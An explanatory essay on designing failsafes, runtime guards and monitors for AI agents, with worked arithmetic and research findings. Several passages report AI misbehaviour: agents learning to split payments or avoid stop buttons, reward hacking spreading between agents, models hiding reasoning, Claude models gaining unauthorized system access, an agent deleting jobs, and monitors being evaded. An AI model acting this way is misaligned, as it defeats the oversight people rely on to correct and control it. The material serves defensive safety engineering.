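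A simple calculation shows why a fixed threshold will often be wrong. Let *q* be the probability that something is wrong, *H* the loss that stopping would prevent if so, and *S* the cost of stopping, which the company bears either way. Stopping is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *S*, or *q* > *S* / *H*.

If the possible loss is $50,000 and stopping the agent on a quiet night costs $100, the company should stop it when the estimated probability of that loss, *q*, reaches 0.2 percent. If stopping it in the middle of the payroll costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The designer has to supply the costs for each stage of each task and a way to estimate *q*. Estimating *q* is difficult when the dangerous cases are the unfamiliar ones.

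### A test covers one version

A valve that passed its test in March is the same valve in June, apart from wear, but by then the company's agent may have a new model, new instructions and three months of notes in its memory.

A model's version can also change without anyone requesting it. Yang used several language models to judge proposed actions and recorded which model answered each call. For one judge, a version other than the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of them only a field in the response record showed the change. The differences between versions can be large. A judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 of 560 dangerous actions in an earlier collection, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 under somewhat different instructions. When Yang retested Sonnet 4.6 with the newer instructions and smaller batches, it wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared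 with 6 in the earlier collection. If the old record of the version is correct, changing the instructions and batch size can disrupt a safeguard as much as changing the model can.

Companies also adapt agents on purpose. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents*, which uses "safety drift" in a different sense, argues that developers typically certify a coding agent only once, at release. It argues that later customisation that looks harmless can make unsafe behaviour possible again, even as the agent stays as useful or becomes more so. A company that monitors only performance would then have no reason to retest the agent's safety, so it needs a change-control rule for which changes invalidate earlier test results.

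### Training that rewards avoiding the failsafe

Suppose the developer trains the office agent with a reward of 1 for every invoice settled by the end of the day. Payments above $10,000 wait for the finance manager, who gets to 60 percent of them in time. Making one large payment then earns 0.6 on average, while splitting it in half earns 1 because neither half has to wait. If the agent happens to split a payment, training will reinforce splitting.

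An agent can learn to evade the limit without wanting to escape control or being programmed to evade it. It can also learn to avoid a stop button if interrupted runs receive less reward than completed ones. Researchers have worked out formally when this happens and how a developer can remove the incentive. Training can also affect the evidence, since penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to leave out the incriminating part. In the office example, fewer payments would exceed the limit, and the company might well conclude that the limit was working.

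### Why more layers help less than they seem to

One response to these difficulties is to add safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail at the same time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares the two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they will all fail one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

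Most real safeguards lie somewhere in between. Suppose the company gives its agent three: a set of payment rules, a second AI model that reviews each payment, and an accountant who approves it. Each misses one bad payment in ten. If the failures are independent,

P(all three fail) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a single shared cause. All three might compare the bank details on an invoice with the same supplier database, for example, which a fraudster has altered. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and defeats all three at once. Each safeguard's other failures, with a probability of about 0.09, remain independent, so

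P(all three fail) ≈ 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.01 + 0.0007 ≈ 0.011.

That is about once in a hundred, or roughly ten times as often. A fourth safeguard that used the same database would reduce only the 0.0007, as would any number of further ones. Halving the probability of the shared cause would roughly halve the total.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 lists values of 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment, such as sensors and valves, and 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics. A tenth is at the top of the range for hardware, but it is probably much too low for AI models that check an AI agent.

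In Yang's experiment, two of the judges each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5 percent. Both missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2 percent of the total, compared with the 1.1 percent or so expected if their failures were independent. Adding a third judge from the same developer reduced the number missed by all of them only to 26. A judge combined with the fixed text patterns missed just 7 actions, or 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent that independence predicts. Yang found no link between the patterns' failures and the judges' but could not establish that they were independent, and no attacker was trying to defeat both. Improving one safeguard may also add nothing to the combined protection. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the patterns' misses by a fifth, but any panel of three judges would already have caught every additional dangerous action it blocked.

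Buying the second model from another company may achieve little, because models from different developers can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Using copies of one model is worse still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

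Separately written versions of a program can share faults, including when AI writes them. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of one program and found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by coding agents, in which researchers again found substantial shared failure. If a company asks one agent to write its payment rules and another to write the tests, both agents may overlook the same problem.

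*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a reasonable objection to these figures. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than simple multiplication predicts, even if neither influences the other. Yang could attribute 32 to 62 percent of the judges' excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on the method. A fraudulent invoice that both reviewers miss still gets paid whatever the explanation, but the explanation matters when choosing a remedy. If some invoices are hard to judge from the text alone, a phone call to the supplier will help more than a third reader of the text.

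### Failures that pass from one agent to another

Agents can also fail together because one reads another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task, and forbade writing code to fit particular tests. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke this last rule to pass the faulty test.

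Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These rates give a rough estimate of how the shared file affects redundancy. Two agents that each cheat independently 7 percent of the time would both cheat in 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5 percent of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat in 0.07 × 0.94, or about 6.6 percent of cases, which is about thirteen times as often.

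Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better when the cheat had no label, with 20 percent of warned agents cheating, compared with 82 percent when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Agents may have treated the "accepted" label as permission. The record also showed them a method that worked, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

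In larger groups, the cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six others. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record.

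The spread is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages should not be applied to invoices. But cheating also arises without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents whose platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the spread in recent real incidents is not yet clear, because the agents that picked up bad behaviour may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

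If the company uses one agent to pay invoices and another to approve them, and both read the payment log, they may treat an irregular payment that once went through as a precedent for the next. The approving agent could instead see only the invoice, the contract and the rules. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In an office, these might be checks against records that the paying agent cannot see.

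### Questions to answer before relying on a failsafe

A better draft of the office agent's failsafe would have to answer the following questions, and most of them apply to any learning system:

- Which observation sets it off, and would that observation change if the cause were something nobody had listed? A daily cap on total payments passes this test better than a list of suspicious phrases.
- Does it add up the agent's actions over a whole task, or over a month, or does it look at each one alone?
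- What happens if the agent is wrong but every component reports that it is working normally?
- What is the safe state at each stage of a task, who can complete or reverse work that the stop has left half done, and what does a needless stop cost?
- Which model, instructions, memory and permissions did the test cover, and which changes require a new one?
- Does the agent earn more when the failsafe does not fire, and can any of its actions affect the trigger or the component that carries out the stop?
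- Of the dangerous cases that this safeguard misses, how many do the others miss too? The company can find out only by running all of them on the same cases, because their separate failure rates do not contain the answer.

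## Simple guards around a learned component

Engineers can sometimes protect a system without listing everything its learned component might do wrong. They let the learned component run the system only while a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep the system safe. They call this runtime assurance because the safety check happens while the system runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one.

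Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but can't prove that a faster one does. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any, and they give it a time limit. A small verified program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is correct no matter how badly the fast program sorts, and the proof would hold even if a person sorted the items by hand in place of the fast program.

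### The recoverable set

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because nobody may know whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is for the guard to reject any command that might take the system beyond the region that the simple controller can handle, and to accept any other command even though it may be wrong. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can manage.

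*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines that region precisely. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. The recoverable set is the smaller set of admissible states from which the backup controller can keep the system inside the set from then on. At every time step,

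1. the learned controller proposes an action;
2. the guard uses a model to predict which states the system could reach before the next check;
3. if all of them are recoverable, the action goes ahead;
4. if any of them is not, the backup controller takes over.

The backup can always recover the system at step 4, because the guard made the same check one step earlier to ensure that the present state would be recoverable. If the model is right, a system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it. Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one must run in time.

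Engineers differ on how much they must prove about the backup beforehand. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. The other has the guard compute the backup's path during operation and keep the latest path that passed the safety check, so that the system can always fall back on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands. The check and the model behind it must still be correct.

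### A braking example

Consider a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. Its state is its speed *v* and the distance left, *d*. The backup controller does nothing except brake, with maximum deceleration *a*, after a reaction time *t*. During the reaction time the car covers *vt*. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The car can stop in time only if

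*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop.

The guard has to act slightly earlier than that, because it checks at intervals. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second and the learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. By the next check the car will be about 2 metres closer and will need 51.4 metres to stop, so the guard must block the command if less than about 53.4 metres remain. This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works or why it issued the command.

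The guard does need the right value of *a*. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 90 metres to stop. A guard that still uses the dry value starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 14 metres per second. The designer can use the wet value everywhere, but then the car brakes much too early on dry days.

The same reasoning applies to traffic. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) cites Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules under which a car must stay far enough back to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If all cars follow the rules, they provably never collide, whatever driving policy each has learned. The proof does not cover roads where some drivers ignore the rules.

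### Shielding a system while it learns

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a system through trial and error, and some of the trials may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a guard, called a shield, that works both during and after training. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

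One example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner must learn to heat the water using little energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry. To build the shield, a program treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst possible flows, and finds the states from which the controller can always prevent both failures. These states are the same as the recoverable set. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

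Shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in all the experiments and usually learned faster. In a simple driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. But if the shield always corrects a learner's unsafe choices, the learner may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training, even if removing it would save computing time.

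The shield's proof also covers only the behaviour described in its model, so it would no longer apply if a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres a second. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, a need they consider unavoidable. Newer software has made shields easier to build, but they still need such a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically, and demonstrates it in small grid worlds, such as a slippery path beside lava, where the software already contains all the rules.

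### Tests in the air and on the track

Real vehicles are a harder test, because no model describes them exactly. In September 2024, a guard flew on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The guard repeatedly calculated how close the aircraft would come to any limit if it began that turn immediately, and blended the two sets of commands accordingly:

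command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

λ is close to 0 far from the limits, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the limits, where the backup has full control.

Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between the altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, and the guard passed all 14 test points. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's actuators behave in a more complicated way than in the model. The guard also intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limits.

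A pilot gave the commands, so these flights did not test the guard with a learned controller. But the guard's calculation does not depend on where a command comes from, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a learned controller. Fourteen test points are too few to estimate the guard's probability of failure on demand.

Tests on a full-sized car show more clearly how much depends on the model. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) told a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor at speeds of up to 75 kilometres an hour. The guard kept the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session, as it did with an autonomous racing controller. It changed the driver's commands 84 percent of the time, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way from the driver.

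In simulation, Sahin and colleagues then gave the guard the wrong value for the road's grip. With a true friction coefficient of 0.92, errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm. An error of 0.20 in either direction made the car leave the corridor in at least 40 percent of runs, and an error of 0.30 did so in roughly 90 percent. Underestimating the grip also caused failures, because overcautious commands can take a car off course. On a more slippery surface, with a coefficient of 0.72, 73 percent of runs failed when the guard overestimated the grip by 0.20, compared with 17 percent when it underestimated the grip by the same amount. The tests on the real car covered only errors small enough to be harmless in simulation.

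This guard is itself a neural network, and Sahin and colleagues describe it as uncertified. It can handle tracks it never saw in training, which a simple formula could not, but it lacks the main attraction of the Simplex design, a provably correct guard.

### What an office or coding agent lacks

Singletary and colleagues say their guard requires a model of how the system moves, a safety requirement expressed as a number that must not fall below zero, and a backup manoeuvre. The guard must also measure the system's current state. The backup needs as much scrutiny as the rest, even in vehicles. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studied adaptive cruise control, found that the emergency fallback could itself violate the safety constraint.

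The office agent that pays invoices has little of this. No equation predicts what a supplier will do after reading an email. A program can check the bank balance and the agent's permissions, but it can't measure how much confidential information a recipient has worked out. Once the agent has sent an email, it has no equivalent of braking.

A coding agent is safer if it works on a separate copy of the code with a record of every version. Restoring the last good version is then a simple, tested fallback, and almost every state is recoverable. But restoring the code does not undo releasing the program, writing to a live database or sending data over the network, so the recoverable set is roughly the states in which the agent has affected only its copy.

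Spending comes closest to the braking example. Let *B* be the budget left, *r* the most the agent can commit per minute, *t* the minutes it takes to block its account, and *C* the cost of orders it has already placed but not yet paid for. The guard must act when *B* falls to

*rt* + *C*.

If the agent can commit $500 a minute, blocking it takes four minutes and $3,000 of orders are outstanding, the guard has to act when $5,000 of the budget is left. Researchers have started to add similar checks to vehicles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing guards mostly deal with local dangers such as collisions, and adds a check on whether a command leaves enough of the budget to complete the mission.

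### Limits that need no model

For everything else, companies use cruder limits. None of them shows that an action is safe, but each rules something out.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. If the access controls work, an agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. Least privilege does not prevent misuse of the permissions the agent does have, so an agent that can read salary records and send email can still email those records.

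**Isolation** confines the agent to an environment, often called a sandbox, from which it cannot reach other files or the network. Both restrictions matter, because an agent with network access can send out any file it can read. Isolation contains all of the agent's effects as long as the sandbox has no flaw, but the sandbox around OpenAI's agents failed in July 2026. Isolation also stops protecting people once someone takes the agent's work out of the sandbox, for example by installing a program the agent wrote.

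A spending limit caps the financial loss in a given period. It has to apply to total spending, so that splitting payments does not get around it, and the bank or payment service should enforce it so that the agent cannot change it. A limit of $5,000 a day still allows a loss of $150,000 in 30 days if nobody checks the account.

If a system must get human approval for every action on a list of irreversible actions, none of them happens without someone's consent, but that person may not have understood the request. Manheim points out that involving people in every decision slows the system to human speed and removes much of the reason for using it. A company therefore has to limit approval to a few actions, and its list may leave out some irreversible ones.

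**Circuit breakers** stop a system when some quantity passes a preset limit. Manheim gives the example of limits on how far the price of a financial asset may move. For an agent, the limit might be 50 deleted files in a minute. Such a rule can catch failures that nobody foresaw because it doesn't depend on knowing their cause. But it acts only after some of the harm has happened, and an agent that deletes one file a minute never triggers it. Manheim considers circuit breakers a much weaker assurance than a provable envelope like the braking rule, and notes that some forms of market manipulation continue despite them.

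Manheim proposes a compromise, the dynamic safety envelope, in which people or software adjust the limits as conditions change. For example, if a system bans propaganda accounts and keeps learning from live data, an attacker could feed it misleading examples until it bans accounts the attacker chooses. If a detector notices that the accounts' behaviour has changed, the system can pause, or leave the new data out of its training, until someone has reviewed the data. People can then make decisions at their own pace, without having to approve every ban. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018. The protection also depends on whether the detector notices the change.

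### The case for assurance outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the general argument for relying on guards. Testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. A single copy of the system would have to run for about 115,000 years to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the level expected of critical aircraft systems. Aircraft engineers therefore combine a feasible amount of testing with a thorough understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so they conclude that developers should trust the learned component as little as possible and rely on conventional components around it.

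They contrast this with efforts to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and internal safeguards, which they consider useful but not enough for strong assurance. Researchers who work on machines controlled by large general-purpose models take a similar view. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts Simplex as the runtime layer because complete verification of realistic systems is still not feasible.

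The argument works best when the guard can measure everything it needs by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate it, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is more difficult because the guard needs information about what is on the road, which usually comes from learned perception software. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and so never determined where she was heading. A correct braking formula does not help if the software reports the wrong obstacle or none.

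A guard can avoid learned perception by using a simple collision detector and the brakes, but these cover only some of the ways cars crash, and sudden braking is an undesirable response to many of them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that assurable guards make interventions that are "crude and possibly unacceptable", while more refined guards depend on machine learning and cannot be assured.

Simulations in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) show how a guard can keep a system from finishing its task. When researchers prevented the learned layer from detecting an obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded car crashed in every run. Cars with a safety layer braked in time but never completed the route, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. In another scenario, a conventional safety layer left the car stalled, while a version in which the two layers cooperated eased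 off the throttle and finished safely. Better mathematics can also make a guard less restrictive. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that how freely a learned controller can act depends on how much of the recoverable region engineers can certify. They construct that region during operation to suit the circumstances, and their guard kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults.

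The trade-off between a guard that is easy to verify and one that lets the agent do its job is worse in open-ended office work. A rule that blocks all outgoing email is easy to verify, but it is useless for an agent whose job is to answer suppliers, and no simple program can tell a sensible contract from a bad one. Simple guards can therefore limit how much money an agent loses and which files it can reach, but they cannot show that its judgement is good. To check its judgement, companies have to use people or learned monitors, which provide weaker assurance than simple guards do.

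Developers can also change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that instead of sharing the road, an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. Similarly, a company could let its agent read invoices and propose payments, while a short conventional program releases the money only if the amount, supplier and bank details match a purchase order and a delivery record that the agent cannot edit. This is close to Sha's sorting example. The agent can be as complicated as the company likes, because the program checks only a few fields and sends any payment that fails to a clerk.

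## Monitoring that sets off a response

Companies use monitors to catch the errors of judgement that simple guards let through. A monitor is a person or program that watches a system's actions or written reasoning for signs of trouble. It is part of a failsafe only if its warning leads to a response soon enough to matter.

### From the log to the response

In the case of the office agent that pays invoices, the program around the model logs every input, output and tool call, with the time, the model version and the account the agent used. The monitor reads some or all of this log. Tool calls show what the agent did. Many models also write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act, and this may show why the agent did it.

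The monitor then turns what it reads into a score. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists several ways to do this: content filters, language models with written instructions on what to look for, classifiers trained for the purpose, and linear probes, which apply a simple formula to the numbers inside a model as it runs. The developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any score above it. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms.

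The Forum describes stronger responses to more serious concerns. A slightly unusual payment could wait for a clerk to review it, while an attempt by the agent to change its own permissions could suspend it immediately and page the engineer on duty. Perez separates what evidence justifies a stop from whose knowledge counts. The distinction matters in the office because an alert that reaches only the engineer or only the finance manager may get the wrong answer. The engineer can read the log but may not know that a supplier has changed banks, while the finance manager knows about the change but can't read the log.

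Monitors also differ in when they read. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company then built a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the company's internal monitoring has instead been offline, which means that it reads the record after the agent has acted. Such a monitor can prevent harm only if

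time to flag + time to review + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that most routes to a catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, which would leave time for offline review. That may be right for a slow scheme involving many copies of a model, but offline review comes too late to stop an agent from deleting files, which takes seconds.

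### What the monitor never reads

A monitor can flag only the runs it checks. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in the company's internal traffic, one monitor checked every output that contained extended reasoning from the most common agent programs. Another, which also received the instructions and earlier steps, checked 25 percent of the steps in which those agents took an action, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use.

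Sampling works better than these figures suggest when runs are long. If a run has ten steps and the monitor reads each with a probability of 25 percent, the chance that it reads at least one is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

At 0.2 percent, the chance is 2 percent, so even a perfect monitor would miss nearly all such runs.

Some agents ran without any monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because no record exists. The company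 has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, and by the end of August it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

A monitor can also stop running without anyone noticing. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on outside contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, as ai.rud.is explains, so nothing reached a reviewer. A later search of the stored chats found no evidence of worrying misuse.

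The alarm was off for eleven months, so the lack of alarms in that time was not evidence that nothing had gone wrong. A faulty pressure transmitter can reveal its failure by giving an out-of-range reading. A developer can make an alarm's failure visible too, by planting a known bad example in the traffic every day and treating a day without the expected alarm as a fault.

### The base-rate problem

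Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of them dangerous. The company's monitor has a recall of 90 percent, so it catches nine of the ten. Its false-alarm rate is only 0.1 percent, but that still produces about 1,000 false alarms from the 999,990 harmless runs. Each day the staff receive about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real.

If *b* is the share of runs that are dangerous (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

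share of alarms that are real = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* = 0.00001, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001, 0.9 percent of alarms are real. Better recall hardly changes this, since even if the monitor caught all ten dangerous runs, 99 percent of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, from 0.1 percent to about 0.0009 percent.

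If each alarm takes ten minutes to read, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours, a full working day for 21 people. Most companies would read only a sample, or raise the threshold until the number of alarms was manageable and accept lower recall.

### A second check and the delay it adds

The usual answer is a second check that is too expensive to run on everything but affordable for the runs that the first monitor flags. It might be a stronger model that reads the whole record and compares it with the task. Suppose this check passes on 90 percent of the dangerous runs it receives and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of each day's million runs:

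| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Passed on by the second check | about 8 | about 50 | 14% |

One person can now read nearly all of a day's alarms, and about one in seven is real. But the two checks together catch 81 percent of dangerous runs instead of 90, so the number missed rises from about 365 a year to nearly 700. If both checks use similar models, the second may also be worse at recognising the subtle cases than its overall recall suggests.

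The second check also takes time. If it takes five minutes per run, an agent that acts every ten seconds can take another 30 actions before the result arrives, and more if a burst of flags creates a queue. The company can prevent these extra actions by pausing a run as soon as the first monitor flags it. About 1,000 harmless runs a day would then lose five minutes each, which matters little for most tasks. But pausing an agent halfway through a payroll may itself do harm, so the company has to decide in advance where a run can safely pause.

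Dangerous events can be far rarer than ten in a million. After the July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. Anthropic had missed one of the four in an earlier, much narrower search because it overlooked a set of transcripts. That incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Two-stage checking can therefore handle very large volumes, but a search run months later can only help investigate harm that has already happened.

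### What Anthropic measured

The best public figures on a working alert chain come from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which assesses whether that model might secretly work against the company. For more than 90 percent of Anthropic employees, a monitor based on the older Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that their coding agents produced.

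Anthropic tested the monitor on four sets of harmful runs. It caught 91 percent of 187 simulated runs with subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, and 98 percent of 46 attacks from other researchers. It also caught all five real runs that staff had edited by hand to include a harmful act. The two larger percentages come from fairly artificial material, some of it generated by much older models. The edited runs are more realistic, but there are only five, and a monitor that caught just 55 percent of such runs would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

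In real use, the monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. A cheaper model removed common kinds of false alarm, another program summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the recall of the monitor but not of the model that filtered its flags, so nobody knew what share of harmful runs would reach the researcher.

The April update partly filled that gap. Anthropic planted five transcripts of harmful behaviour, which people had staged in an exercise, among a day's real traffic. The second stage, which discards 95 percent of flags, surfaced four of them. It also discarded the first monitor's flags on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, so neither incident reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because the second stage concentrates on paths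 to catastrophe. A filter built for one kind of harm can thus discard correct warnings about another, so a company needs to test its filter on every kind of harm it wants reported.

The chain did find several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. Anthropic also trained a test model to insert flaws into code under unusual conditions. The company's audit before deployment missed it, but monitoring caught it. This is a good reason to monitor even a model that has passed its tests, because an audit covers only the situations its designers thought to create.

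Anthropic later let the monitor reason in writing before giving its score. Across 69 runs in which an agent had succeeded at a hidden harmful task, the share the monitor caught rose from 70 to 93 percent. The share of internal traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3 to 1 percent, though the two figures come from different periods, so the traffic may have changed too. Nearly all internal traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 percent, ten times the 0.1 percent in the example above.

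Recall would be lower than any of these figures against an agent that knew the monitor's weak points. A staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring, and the most effective approach succeeded nearly every time. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses and thinks its current models are unlikely to find and use the others unaided. The recall figures therefore depend on what the models know and can do, which Anthropic has to check again for each new model.

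### For and against reading the model's reasoning

An agent's reasoning can reveal a bad purpose behind actions that look innocent. Suppose the office agent moves a payment from Monday to Friday. The action log shows an ordinary change of date, but the reasoning might show that the agent chose Friday because the finance manager is away that day and cannot review the payment.

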